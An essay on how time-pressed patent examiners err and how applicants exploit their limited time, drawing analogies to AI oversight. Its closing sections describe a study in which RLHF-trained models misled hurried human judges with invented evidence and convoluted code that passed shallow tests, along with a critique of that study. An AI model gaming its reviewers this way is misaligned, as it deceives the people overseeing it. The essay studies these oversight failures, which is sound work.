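Frakes and Wasserman tested this in 2013 on 4.7 million applications from about twenty years. Grant rates can change for many reasons, such as the quality of applications, so they checked whether the gap between the more and less profitable groups widened when the office was short of money. According to Wasserman's testimony, the gap did widen, with grant rates rising notably more for large companies and for technologies with high renewal rates when fees failed to cover costs.

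The comparison is persuasive because a general change in the quality of applications should affect both groups. But it does not show how the office's finances influence an examiner's decisions, since his salary does not depend on the fees from his cases. The office also seems to have responded to the incentive only during shortfalls, so fees can't explain why hurried examiners lean towards granting in ordinary years.

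In *Decreasing the Patent Office’s Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman propose raising examination fees to cover the full cost and abolishing the issue fee. Owners would still pay renewal fees, but the office's budget would no longer depend on them. At 2016 costs, a large company would have paid $4,200 to apply instead of $1,600, whether or not it got a patent.

Duffy recounts that the office also gave its primary mission as "to help customers get patents" from 1999 until 2002, when it dropped the phrase after heavy criticism. Most of the decisions in the study of promotions came later, so the slogan is unlikely to explain the study's results.

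### Do examiners recognise weak applications?

If examiners can't tell weak applications from strong ones, they need more time or better training. If they can tell and grant the weak ones anyway, changing the rules might help more. Lei and Wright tried to find out which is true by looking at how hard examiners searched. An examiner who can't tell the difference should search about equally hard on every application, but one who suspects that an application is weak should search harder on it, because he needs documents to reject it.

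Their model assumes that an applicant who persists always gets a patent in the end, but that the more prior art the examiner finds, the likelier the applicant is to give up. Let *e* be the examiner's search effort, from 0 to 1, and *q* the probability, in his judgement, that the application does not qualify. Searching costs him *C*₀*e*². The applicant persists with probability 1 − *e*, and granting a bad patent costs the examiner *C*₁ in reputation or conscience. He chooses *e* to minimise

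> *C*₀*e*² + *C*₁(1 − *e*)*q*

which gives

> *e* = *C*₁*q* / 2*C*₀

The more an examiner doubts an application, the harder he searches, so patents granted after a thorough search should be weaker, on average, than those granted after a quick look.

To test this, Lei and Wright took 22,300 US patents filed from 1990 to 1995 whose owners had also applied in Europe. They used software that compares the language of patents to find similar earlier patents that each one did not cite, and counted these as missed. They calculated the missed patents as a share of all relevant earlier patents, cited or missed, where a high share means a light search. They then checked what had happened to the European applications. The office had granted 60 percent and rejected 6 percent, and applicants had withdrawn 28 percent.

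Patents with a higher share of missed documents were more likely to be granted in Europe. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of that share raised the chance of a European patent by about 5 percentage points, from around 65 percent. The pattern held among patents that the same examiner handled in the same technology and year. US examiners seem to have searched harder on the applications that later failed.

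The software is imprecise. Lei and Wright tried it on six well-known patents that the US office had revoked after a non-profit group challenged them. It flagged the decisive earlier patents as missed in three cases, and found them in five with a looser test of similarity. Lei and Wright also found that the pattern held for the 41.5 percent of patents where the European search report came out before the US patent, which suggests that it didn't arise from European searchers copying the Americans' lists, gaps included. The heavily "missed" documents didn't seem to be harder to find either, since European searches for those inventions took less time.

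Lei and Wright concluded that rules favouring applicants probably matter more than examiners' ignorance, and that the office could weed out many weak patents without giving examiners more time. The version published in the *Journal of Public Economics*, *Why weak patents?* (2017), is more cautious. Its abstract says that examiners can identify a substantial portion of the weak patents they issue, but leaves for further research the question of why the system makes so little use of this ability.

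The earlier conclusion is too strong. A 5-point difference suggests only that examiners have some idea which applications are weak. The sample also contains only granted patents, as Frakes and Wasserman note in their survey *Empirical Scholarship on the Prosecution Process at the PTO*, so it leaves out every weak application that an examiner recognised and successfully rejected. Grant rates also rise when examiners are promoted, which should not happen if hours made no difference, because examiners work under the same presumption before and after promotion.

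The two findings fit together if an examiner needs time to turn a suspicion into a rejection. He can form a hunch about the walking stick right away, but he has to find the shoe patent and write an argument before he can act on it. If he runs out of time to prove his suspicion, the presumption leads him to grant the patent. If this is right, more hours or a lighter burden of proof would reduce wrong grants, though the lighter burden would also produce more wrong rejections. We don't know how the two remedies compare, because neither study covered a change in the presumption.

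### Choosing a default for AI work

None of these studies is about AI, but anyone overseeing an AI system also needs a rule for cases they have no time to settle.

Suppose an AI system rewrites a shop's payment software, and the company accepts any change unless a reviewer can show a flaw. The reviewer suspects that two purchases in the same second might charge one customer twice. Building a test to prove it would take a day and she has an hour, so the change goes live. She is in the same position as the examiner with a gut feeling, and the company will record only that she raised no objection.

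Suppose an AI agent wants to delete a set of old customer files, and the rule is to refuse unless the agent shows that the deletion is safe. The agent has to list every program that reads the files and demonstrate that a backup can restore them. If the reviewer has no time to check this evidence, the files stay, which wastes some storage and delays the job. This rule suits a reviewer with little time because the agent does most of the work of proving the deletion is safe, but she still has to judge whether the list is complete.

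A rule can also require permission but make it easier to grant than to refuse. Many agents run a command only after the user approves it. Approving takes one click and no explanation, while refusing means reading the command and finding another way to do the job. This puts the user in much the same position as an examiner who can allow a claim without giving reasons. The approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully users read requests. If 98 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 98, only two fewer than someone who approves everything without looking.

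Reversing the default, so that unsettled work is refused, would also hold up sound work. Suppose an AI system submits 100 pieces of work, of which 90 are sound, and the reviewer has time to settle 60. If the other 40 are a typical mix, accepting them all lets through 4 bad pieces, while refusing them all holds up 36 sound ones. The company should refuse them only if accepting a bad piece does more than nine times as much harm as refusing a sound one. In general, if a fraction *p* of the unsettled work is bad, the break-even ratio is (1 − *p*)/*p*, which falls to two when a third of the work is bad.

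The examiners' rushed rejections suggest another drawback of a strict default. Most applicants eventually overcame these provisional rejections, but each one added 50 days on average, and they sent more applications back for another round. An AI system can resubmit refused work within minutes, so its own delay might be trivial, but the reviewer has to look at everything again. If she has no more time than before, a strict default could leave her with more resubmissions than she can review.

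Accepting by default does harm that is less visible. Between 1793 and 1836 the US patent office registered patents without examining them, and Duffy writes that this made all patent rights less reliable, because having a patent was no real sign that it was valid. A reviewer's approval would lose its value in the same way if she approved everything she didn't have time to read.

Examiners at a deadline preferred the mistake they could correct later, and that seems a sensible rule for people overseeing AI too. Under that rule, a company can set different defaults for different actions. If engineers can undo a change to a website's layout in a minute, they can accept it unless somebody finds a flaw. Deleting the only copy of a database should wait until somebody has shown that it is safe.

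## How often examiners are wrong, and how anyone can tell

The right default for unsettled work depends on how much of it is bad, and nobody knows that share for patents. No list of truly valid patents exists to check examiners' decisions against, so researchers look for cases where a court, an auditor or a foreign patent office has judged the same invention again. Their estimates of the share of US patents that were wrongly granted range from about 1 percent to 28 percent, and one estimate for German patents is above 70 percent. The estimates differ partly because researchers define a bad patent differently. Chien (2018), a law professor, writes that patent quality has no consistent definition, much less an agreed measure.

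### Patents that end up in court

A company facing a large damages claim has a strong reason to search for prior art, and it can pay for far more than an examiner's 20 hours. *Where's the Innovation* (Miller, 2013) cites a 2003 survey in which the median case with $1 million to $25 million at stake cost each side $2 million. According to a study that GAO cites, courts invalidate about 40 percent of the patents challenged before them.

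But *Low-Quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* (de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) points out that only about 0.1 percent of patents go to trial, and that those few are unusual. Suppose companies quarrel over 1,000 patents. In 800 cases the patent is plainly sound, so the accused company pays for a licence. In 100 it is plainly bad, so the owner never sues. Courts see only the remaining 100, which are close calls, and strike down 40. The true share of bad patents is then 14 percent. If 200 had been plainly sound and 700 plainly bad, courts would still have struck down 40 of the 100 close calls, but the true share would be 74 percent. We therefore can't work out the share of bad patents from the court figure alone.

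Miller tried to correct for this. He collected 980 patents whose novelty or obviousness courts had ruled on, in lawsuits filed between 2000 and 2010, and found that 37 percent had lost at least some of the disputed claims. He matched each with two other patents filed on the same day. His model jointly estimates a patent's chance of reaching a ruling and its chance of then failing, and allows for unrecorded traits that affect both. If patents that seemed unlikely to reach court fail unusually often there, a hidden weakness probably brought them to court, so the model's estimated failure rate for the rest is lower. Miller estimates that 28 percent of all patents would be found at least partly invalid if litigated. The figure is 39 percent for software and 56 percent for business methods.

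De Rassenfosse and colleagues object that Miller's correction accounts for the choice between settling and going to trial, but not for which patents are disputed in the first place. They can't say whether this makes the 28 percent estimate too high or too low. A separate reason to think it too low is that courts presume a patent is valid and require "clear and convincing evidence" against it, so they uphold some patents that an examiner with the same documents should have rejected.

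In Germany, where a separate court decides on validity, the results are much worse. Henkel and Zischka (2015), in *Why most patents are invalid*, report that from 2010 to 2012 the Federal Patent Court declared 45 percent of the patents it ruled on wholly invalid and another 33 percent partly invalid. According to their university, TUM, they concluded that a random sample of active German patents would fail about as often. De Rassenfosse and colleagues note that Henkel and Zischka looked carefully for selection effects and found none that were statistically significant. This is weak evidence that selection effects are absent, because companies often decide whether to fight a patent based on information that their lawyers have but databases don't record.

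IPKat's *Are most patents in Germany valid after all?* (2016), a post on an intellectual property blog, describes a different objection from Aloys Hüttermann. Only about half of the companies sued for patent infringement in Germany challenge the patent's validity. Hüttermann counts the unchallenged patents as valid. Since 22 percent of the challenged ones survive intact, this brings the overall survival rate to about 60 percent. The blog's reply was that a defendant may think a patent is invalid but not challenge it because he expects to win by showing that he never infringed it. Unless somebody examines the unchallenged patents, either assumption about their validity is a guess.

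### The office's own audits

The USPTO avoids selection bias by auditing a random sample of about 12,000 office actions a year, roughly 1 percent of the total. In fiscal 2023 its quality reviewers found that 98 percent complied with the rules on eligible subject matter, 96 percent with those on novelty, 94 percent with those on disclosure and 92 percent with those on obviousness. The share that complied with all four was 84 percent. The office has a goal for each of the four rates but not for the combined one.

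That lower figure is to be expected given the other four. If mistakes on different requirements were independent of each other, about 81 percent of actions would meet every requirement. If all the mistakes fell on the same actions, 92 percent would. An applicant or competitor needs the combined figure because failing one requirement is enough to make a patent invalid.

The 16 percent figure comes from a sample of all office actions, including first rejections that an examiner may correct in the next round, so it isn't the share of patents wrongly granted. When auditors find a faulty allowance, the office can sometimes fix it before the patent issues. But auditors can also miss wrong grants, because they will pass a patent if they, like the examiner, don't find the prior art that invalidates it. The USPTO studied patents that its own appeal board had overturned and found that in most instances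 the examiner had never seen the prior art that the challengers used.

GAO also found that between fiscal 2021 and May 2024 the office changed the outcomes of 41 completed audits, 39 of them from a fail to a pass. Managers generally may withdraw an auditor's objection but may not add one, and the audit results count towards their bonuses. This is a bad rule, but missed prior art is a much larger worry. The 41 changes, among more than 40,000 audits, can't have moved the 84 percent figure by more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

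### One invention, five patent offices

De Rassenfosse and colleagues checked examiners' decisions by comparing how different patent offices ruled on the same inventions. Their sample covered 408,133 inventions, and over a million applications, filed between 2000 and 2006 in at least two of the five largest offices (the US, European, Japanese, Korean and Chinese). Two offices may disagree because one has a higher standard or because one made a mistake, and the study's main contribution is to separate these two causes.

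In their model every invention has a merit *c*, which nobody observes directly, and every office has a threshold *τ*. Leaving out adjustments for such things as the number of claims and whether the applicant is local, an office grants a patent when

> *c* − *τ* + *e* > 0

where *e* is a random error that stands for the particular examiner's judgement that day. If an office grants a patent although *c* is below its threshold, the model counts a wrong grant. If it rejects an application whose *c* is above the threshold, the model counts a wrong rejection.

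| Office | Estimated threshold | Wrong grants, share of the office's patents | Wrong rejections, share of its applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0 (reference point) | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| United States | 0.90 | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| South Korea | 1.21 | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Europe | 1.84 | 6.2% | 3.5% |
| Japan | 2.40 | 9.5% | 2.2% |

The strictest office has the most wrong grants because the model holds each office to its own standard. An office that granted everything would have a wrong-grant rate of zero. The US rate of 1.2 percent therefore means that examiners seldom fall below the American standard, but it does not show whether that standard is high enough. Another 19.2 percent of US patents in the sample met the American standard but failed a stricter one at another office.

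The model also misses any mistake that every office makes, because it classed all unanimous decisions as correct. If the decisive document is an old product catalogue that no examiner will ever find, five offices will grant the patent and the model will record five correct grants. De Rassenfosse and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why courts strike down so many more patents than their figures would suggest. An earlier study that they cite, by Palangkaraya, Jensen and Webster, also compared US decisions with European and Japanese ones, but measured an invention's merit by how often later patents cited it. It put wrong grants at 9.8 percent. The two studies' estimates differ by a factor of eight, though their designs are much the same.

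### Wrong rejections

Wrong rejections usually go unnoticed because the inventor gives up, whereas a wrong grant may eventually lead a competitor with enough money to sue. In the five-office study, US examiners rejected 27,996 applications, and the model classes 16,638 of those rejections (59 percent) as wrong. But the US office rejected only 9 percent of the applications in this sample, so wrongly rejecting even a small share of the many good applications is enough to make most rejections wrong.

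Matcham and Schankerman (2023), in *Screening Property Rights for Innovation*, studied both kinds of error with a different method. They used software to turn the text of 20 million patent claims into numbers and measured how far each claim was from the closest one in any earlier patent. They then found the smallest distance each examiner had ever accepted and used the largest of these as the minimum a claim should meet, so the strictest examiner sets the standard. Finally, they built a model of the bargaining between applicant and examiner, fitted it to decisions from 2010 to 2015 and simulated the results.

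In their simulations, 83 percent of claims would be too close to earlier patents even if applicants asked for no more than they had invented, and on average applicants overstate their inventions by about 8 percent. After examiners make applicants narrow their claims, 7 percent of granted claims are still too close. Since a patent usually has several claims, 19 percent of patents contain at least one such claim, though most of these claims are only slightly too close. Among abandoned applications, 36 percent contain at least one claim that deserved a patent. *How well does patent screening work?* (Phillips and Schankerman, 2026), a podcast episode about the newest version of the work, gives similar figures of 81 percent for initial claims and about a third for abandoned applications.

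These numbers depend heavily on the measure of distance. It compares only wording, and only with earlier patents, so an old idea can pass as an invention if it is put in new words or was described only in a journal. Not every abandoned claim is an examiner's mistake, either. An examiner should reject an application if even one claim fails. In the model, an invention also has a 14 percent chance of becoming obsolete in each round of bargaining, and the applicant may then no longer care about it.

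The Sunwater Institute (2024), a policy group, used three methods and concluded that wrong grants are rare and wrong rejections more common. The five-office study points the same way. But such comparisons are easy to get wrong, because the percentages often refer to different totals. By Matcham and Schankerman's rates, 19 percent of patents contain a bad claim and 36 percent of failed applications contain a good one. If 68 of every 100 applications become patents, the rate in Frakes and Wasserman's study of promotions, then about 13 of the 68 patents contain a bad claim and about 12 of the 32 failed applications contain a good one, so the two errors are about equally common.

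### Which examiner gets the case

Supervisors assign applications within an art unit more or less at random, so if examiners differ, an applicant's outcome depends partly on luck. In one study that Frakes and Wasserman review in their survey of the field, Lichtman measured how much the wording of claims changed between application and patent in about 2,200 cases. He found that differences among examiners accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how strictly they edited. In more than 1.5 million applications, Frakes and Wasserman found that the year an examiner joined the office affected their grant rate for the rest of their career. Examiners who had joined when the office's culture and training favoured granting continued to grant more.

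Differences of this kind set a minimum on the number of mistakes, even when nobody knows which patents are valid. Suppose two examiners each receive 100 similar applications, and one grants 60 and the other 80. If 70 should be granted, each examiner gets at least 10 wrong. If 60 should be granted, the lenient one gets at least 20 wrong. Whatever the right number is, the two together make at least 20 mistakes in 200 decisions, an error rate of at least 10 percent.

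The true error rate could be much higher. Two examiners who each grant 70 applications may be granting different ones. And if the office trained a whole generation of examiners badly, they will agree with one another but still be wrong.

### What happens when applicants send more bad applications

The share of patents that are bad depends on what applicants send in as well as on how good the examiners are, a point that Chien (2016), in *Comparative Patent Quality*, makes against critics who blame only the patent office. Let *b* be the share of applications that are bad, *g* the chance that an examiner grants a bad one and *r* the chance that he rejects a good one. Then

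> share of patents that are bad = *bg* / [*bg* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)]

Suppose the office decides 1,000 applications, 300 of them bad, and its examiners grant 20 percent of the bad ones and reject 10 percent of the good ones. (These numbers are invented.) The examiners then grant 60 bad applications and 630 good ones, so 60 of the 690 patents, or about 9 percent, are wrong grants. The table shows what happens if applicants send more bad applications while the examiners' error rates stay the same.

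| Bad applications per 1,000 | Bad ones granted | Good ones granted | Grant rate | Share of patents that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60 | 630 | 69% | 9% |
| 600 | 120 | 360 | 48% | 25% |
| 800 | 160 | 180 | 34% | 47% |

The grant rate falls by half, so the office looks stricter, but nearly half of its patents are now bad. Doubling the bad applications from 300 to 600 raises the share of bad patents from 9 percent to 25 percent. Doubling the examiners' chance of granting a bad application instead would raise it only to 16 percent. The extra bad applications have a larger effect because they also replace good ones.

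In practice the examiners' error rates would probably change. If many more bad applications arrived, examiners might become more suspicious. But a rejection takes longer to write than an allowance, so they would also have less time for each application, and *g* could rise when it does the most harm.

The same formula applies to a team that reviews an AI system's code. If a new model writes more programs that look right but aren't, and the reviewers are just as careful as before, they will accept a smaller share of its programs, and more of those they accept will be wrong. A falling acceptance rate would then be a warning, but the team might well take it as a sign that review is working.

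### Tests with an answer key

Researchers who study AI oversight often avoid all this by testing overseers on questions whose answers the researchers already know, so they can count mistakes in both directions. Ajeya Cotra proposed a version of this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She called it sandwiching, because the AI knows more about the task than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts have to get good answers out of the AI without expert help, and experts then score the results. If the non-experts come close to the experts' standard, their way of supervising the AI works, at least on that task. The test puts non-experts in a position like the one everyone will be in once AI systems know more than any human expert.

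Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered exam questions in subjects they didn't know, and questions about long texts they didn't have time to read properly. They could consult a chatbot that often made mistakes. They did substantially better with its help than the chatbot did alone, and better than people without it, though still worse than experts. Some participants must therefore have recognised when not to believe the chatbot.

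Rein and colleagues made harder material for such tests in *GPQA* (2023), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in a question's field answered 65 percent correctly. Skilled people from other fields spent more than half an hour on each question on average and could search the web, but the extra time made up for little of the knowledge they lacked. They answered 34 percent correctly, while guessing would have earned 25 percent.

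In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its o1 model had outscored experts with doctorates on a selection of these questions, and models have improved a great deal since. Sandwiching requires experts who outperform the model, and for a growing number of tasks there are none. Researchers can still use questions whose answers they know in some other way, such as by having a computer check a proof, or they can hide part of the evidence from the non-experts. But much of the work that people want to hand over to AI, such as deciding which of two research plans is better, has no known answers to check against.

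Tests with answer keys therefore also have a selection problem, because they contain questions that somebody has managed to settle, unlike the disputed patents that reach court. An overseer may do well on settled questions and badly on disputed ones. The answer key can also be wrong if the expert who wrote it and the people who checked it share a misconception, just as five patent offices can overlook the same catalogue.

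Even a test with a perfect answer key can misstate how often a reviewer's refusals are correct at work, if the test has a different mix of good and bad programs. Suppose she catches 90 percent of bad programs and passes 90 percent of good ones, and half the programs in the test are bad. Nine out of ten of her refusals in the test are correct. At work her error rates are the same, but only 20 of every 1,000 programs are bad. She refuses 18 of those and 98 good ones, so about five out of six refusals are mistaken, and her colleagues may stop taking them seriously.

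Where there is no answer key, the patent evidence suggests checking a random sample, as auditors do, but with the thoroughness of a court. Courts see only a small, unusual set of patents, and auditors may miss problems that take days to find. The patent office could draw 400 patents at random and have specialists spend 200 hours on each. This would take as much time as 4,000 ordinary examinations, less than 1 percent of a year's work, and would estimate the share of wrong grants to within about 4 percentage points. The closest existing work seems to be a study by Paradise, Andrews and Holbrook, which de Rassenfosse and colleagues cite. They checked 1,167 claims in 74 patents on human genes by hand and found problems with 38 percent of the claims, but that is one contentious field.

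A company could do the same with AI-written code by choosing a few accepted programs at random each month and giving its best engineers a week to break each one. It should also include some rejected programs, to learn how often it turns away good work.

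## How applicants exploit limited review time

Applicants and their lawyers know roughly how little time an examiner has, and some may plan around it. Examiners accuse applicants of rewriting claims late, burying important documents in long lists, and writing claims that hide the invention. Researchers have also searched patent records for signs that applicants leave out prior art they know about or steer applications towards lenient examiners.

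These tactics are hard to tell apart from a lawyer's ordinary job of getting the client as broad a patent as possible. One rough test, which has no legal standing, is whether the applicant would do the same if the examiner had unlimited time. The applicant might well still open with a broad claim, as people do in any negotiation, but would have no reason to hold a feature back until the examiner had used up most of the available hours.

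### Rewriting the claims after the first action

Suppose the inventor of the lighted walking stick opens with a claim to "an elongate support with a source of light". The examiner soon finds old lamps on poles and rejects the claim. He can't tell from it what she thinks is new, so he doesn't know what else to search for. She then replaces it with a much narrower claim that adds a pressure switch, a timer and a spring that charges the battery at each step. He has never searched for the charging spring, and he has already earned most of his work credit for the application.

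Suppose each hour of searching gives the examiner a one in ten chance (an invented rate) of finding the document that defeats the applicant's claim to the spring. If her original claim had mentioned the spring, six hours of searching would have given him a 47 percent chance of finding the document. In a four-hour second round, with two hours for searching, his chance is 19 percent.

Examiners described this practice to GAO. One said some applicants amend "to the point where it is essentially a new application", which takes as much work as the original but earns the examiner much less credit. Another said four hours was not enough to re-examine a completely rewritten set of claims. In a fiscal 2023 survey by the office, examiners wrote that applicants do this because "they want to force an allowance".

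USPTO officials agreed that it happens but gave a different reason. An applicant often doesn't know when she files whether the invention will sell, so she spends little on the first claims. Once it looks valuable, she pays a lawyer to write better ones. She also doesn't know everything in the prior art, and she learns from the examiner's first action what she has to give up. Matcham and Schankerman's simulations support this explanation, since even applicants who never overstated their inventions would have to amend most of their claims.

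GAO reported what examiners said but did not count how often applicants hold features back. Researchers could look for the practice in the records. If lawyers save features for the second round to exploit the examiner's lack of time, they should do it more with GS-14 examiners, who have the least time. Lawyers can usually recognise these examiners from their sole signatures on decisions. If the practice is equally common with beginners, the officials' explanation is probably right.

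Examiners also complain about the number of claims, though very large sets of claims are rare. The basic fee covers 20 claims. According to *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), the Federal Register rule that set the office's current fees, 11 percent of applications have one to ten extra claims and 3 percent have more than ten. Applications in the 3 percent group average 34 extra claims, at $200 each.

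The patent office ran a pilot program, now closed, that gave examiners extra hours to search and to consider the applicant's response after a final rejection.

### Long lists of prior art

Applicants disclose the prior art they know of in a list called an information disclosure statement. In 77 percent of applications, the applicant submits fewer than 25 documents, but a few applications have thousands or even tens of thousands. Examiners in some of GAO's focus groups said that applicants send long lists knowing that nobody will have time to read them.

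Suppose an applicant lists 300 documents in random order, two of which would each defeat her claim. If the examiner has an hour and spends a minute on each document, he reads 60 of them and has about a 36 percent chance of seeing at least one of the two, even though she has disclosed both. If she had listed only 25 documents, he would have seen both.

The office gives examiners about 80,000 extra hours a year to read large lists of documents, at a cost of $10 million. About 13 percent of the half a million applications each year list more than 50 documents, so the extra time comes to a little over an hour for each of these applications.

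Long citation lists can have plausible innocent explanations. USPTO officials told GAO that applicants may be afraid of seeming to leave something out on purpose. *Duty of Disclosure for Patent Applicants*, an ACC Docket article for company lawyers, describes "cross-citing", in which a legal department automatically copies the citations from all of an applicant's related patents. Companies with many patents do this to reduce their legal risk. According to the National Law Review, biotechnology applications often grow out of grant proposals and draft manuscripts, whose references carry over.

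The law requires an applicant to disclose only documents that bear on whether she should get the patent, and she may leave out any that add nothing to what the examiner already has. But she can lose the patent years later over an omission, and until recently she could add 200 irrelevant documents for free. A cautious lawyer would send a long list even to an examiner with unlimited time, so caution seems enough to explain most long lists, though perhaps not those with tens of thousands of documents.

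The office has tested how much the lists matter, using a unit of experienced examiners that had 36 members in 2024. Some of them decided whether an application deserved a patent before they looked at the applicant's list. According to GAO, about 93 percent then left their first office action unchanged. The lists may contain little of use, or the examiners may have missed important documents buried in them. The result was preliminary, and people are often reluctant to revise a decision they have just made.

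In 2006 the office proposed that applicants who listed more than 20 documents should explain why they were relevant. It never adopted the rule, and instead began giving examiners extra time. Since 19 January 2025 it has charged for long lists:

| Documents the applicant has listed so far | Share of applications | Total fee |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 87% | None |
| 51 to 100 | 5% | $200 |
| 101 to 200 | 4% | $500 |
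| More than 200 | 4% | $800 |

The fee shifts some of the cost to the applicants who cause it, but it is a weak deterrent. At the office's own cost of $125 an hour, $800 pays for about six and a half hours of reading. An applicant with 5,000 documents pays the same $800 as one with 201, though reading her documents would take 83 hours at a minute each. An applicant with 300 documents could save $300 by cutting a third of them, but her lawyer would have to read them to know which to cut. The 2006 rule would have helped examiners more, because somebody who knew the invention would have had to sort the documents.

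### Leaving documents out

An applicant can also withhold a damaging document. A hurried examiner is less likely to find it independently, so withholding it is more likely to work.

Lampe (*Strategic Citation*, 2012) concluded from citation data that applicants withhold between 21 and 33 percent of relevant citations. Companies were significantly less likely to withhold citations in chemicals and drugs. How much they withheld also varied with the size of their patent portfolio and signs of the patent's value, which would fit a deliberate strategy.

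Kuhn, Younge and Marco dispute all this in a later paper, *Strategic Citation: A Reassessment* (2021). They argue that Lampe's method matches neither the legal standards for disclosure nor the way courts identify deliberate withholding. After compiling more comprehensive data, they found no evidence that applicants withhold citations.

Under the legal standard, if the inventor discloses the 1931 walking stick with a lamp in its lower end, she doesn't have to disclose a 1935 stick with the same features, because the examiner would learn nothing new from it. A researcher who counts every relevant document missing from her list would wrongly count the 1935 stick as withheld. A fair count would include only documents that she knew about and that would have given the examiner new information. Lampe's figures are therefore a poor guide to how often applicants cheat. But finding no evidence of withholding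 doesn't show that it never happens, since an applicant who successfully hides a document may leave no trace of having known about it.

The duty also covers only what the applicant knows. A company that never searches for prior art has nothing to disclose, so the examiner has to do the whole search. This may be a deliberate tactic or just a way to save money, and we can't tell which from citation records.

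### Steering an application to a lenient examiner

Applicants can gain from differences among examiners. Lemley and Sampat found that examiners who regularly cite less prior art are more likely to grant patents. If one examiner grants 80 percent of applications and another grants 60 percent of similar ones, an applicant assigned to one of them at random has a 70 percent chance of a patent. If she can raise her chance of getting the more lenient examiner from 50 to 70 percent, her chance of a patent rises to 74 percent.

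Barber and Diestre (2022), in *Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner‐shopping?*, argue that some companies avoid tough examiners by timing their citations. The documents an applicant cites influence which examiner gets the application, and the applicant can cite some before the office picks an examiner and add others afterwards. According to Barber and Diestre, companies tend to start by citing patents that lenient examiners handled and hold back those that tough examiners handled until the office has picked an examiner.

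Barber and Diestre found evidence in 9,763 applications from 2000 to 2006 that companies try to get lenient examiners. The companies most likely to do this were developing important technologies in fields crowded with other companies' patents. The practice was also more common where lawsuits were rare. That makes sense, because lenient examiners tend to grant weaker patents, which courts are more likely to strike down. Barber and Diestre conclude that fields with few challenges fill up with weak patents.

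The tactic can work only if applications don't go to examiners purely at random. Righi and Simcoe found strong evidence in *Patent Examiner Specialization* that examiners specialise in particular technologies even within an art unit, more so in biotechnology and chemistry than in computers and software. Frakes and Wasserman's assumption that assignment within a unit is generally random is therefore only an approximation. Specialisation also suggests an innocent reason for some late citations. A tough specialist may reject an application by citing patents from his own past cases, and the applicant may then look up similar patents she hadn't known about and add them to her list.

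The evidence for steering is still stronger than the evidence for most other tactics, because it is hard to see why carelessness would delay citations to tough examiners' patents in particular. But steering exploits how the office assigns applications, and it would work even if every examiner had unlimited time. Giving examiners less time per application might make it more valuable, if that widens the gap between lenient and tough examiners.

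The assignment system has also changed since those applications. In October 2020 the office introduced an algorithm that compares an application's technology codes with the codes of the cases each examiner has handled. An applicant who wanted to influence the assignment would probably try to change the application's codes, for example by describing a payment method mainly as network equipment. Examiners complain to GAO about applications that reach the wrong person, but they blame the routing system.

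### Unusual words

An examiner who searches for "walking stick" and "lamp" may miss a patent that calls them an "ambulatory support member" and a "distal photon source". If an inventor uses such terms in her own application, the examiner has to spend some of his hours working out what they mean before he can search for the ordinary objects.

In surveys from 2021 to 2023, examiners said that applicants don't write clear claims or claims that capture the idea of the invention. These complaints about clarity don't show that applicants choose odd words to defeat a search, and GAO doesn't report how often applicants do this.

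Lawyers have honest reasons to write this way. "Elongate support" covers a crutch or a ski pole as well as a walking stick, so it gives the client more protection. New inventions may also have no ordinary name yet. Of the accusations against applicants, this one has the least evidence. A researcher could test it by rewriting a sample of claims in plain words and giving examiners one version or the other, with the same time limit. If they found much less prior art for the originals, the wording would be slowing them down, whether or not the lawyers intended it.

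### Training an AI system against a hurried judge

AI developers can produce similar behaviour without anyone planning it, because training on people's ratings can favour answers that only look right. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict the ratings, then train the AI model to get high scores from the reward model.

An early experiment on this, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more for correct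 verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

For the question task, Wen and colleagues trained separate models with two reward models. One predicted people's judgements on this kind of question, and the other predicted which chatbot answers people prefer in general. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

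| Task | Judges' wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the trained models' work, although it was barely more often correct. With the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than a coin toss. They put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the questions both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

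The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on running their own tests. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of a student's tests, while those from the original model typically failed the first. One such program from the trained model passed every test the student had written but only 27 percent of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent but failed more obviously.

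A program that is hard to read but passes the usual tests resembles a patent claim that is hard to interpret but survives a quick search. This is only an analogy. Wen and colleagues never varied the time limits, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the judges' error came from lack of time, or whether thirty minutes would have been enough.

### How far the result holds

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised a serious objection to the experiment. They went through the code and found that in the question task the reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check it. The model in training received only the beginning of the passage, which in 86 to 88 percent of cases didn't contain enough information to settle the question. A model that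 can't find the right answer can improve its score only by arguing more persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and they saw no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell. So missing information can't fully explain the original result. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the tests with human judges.

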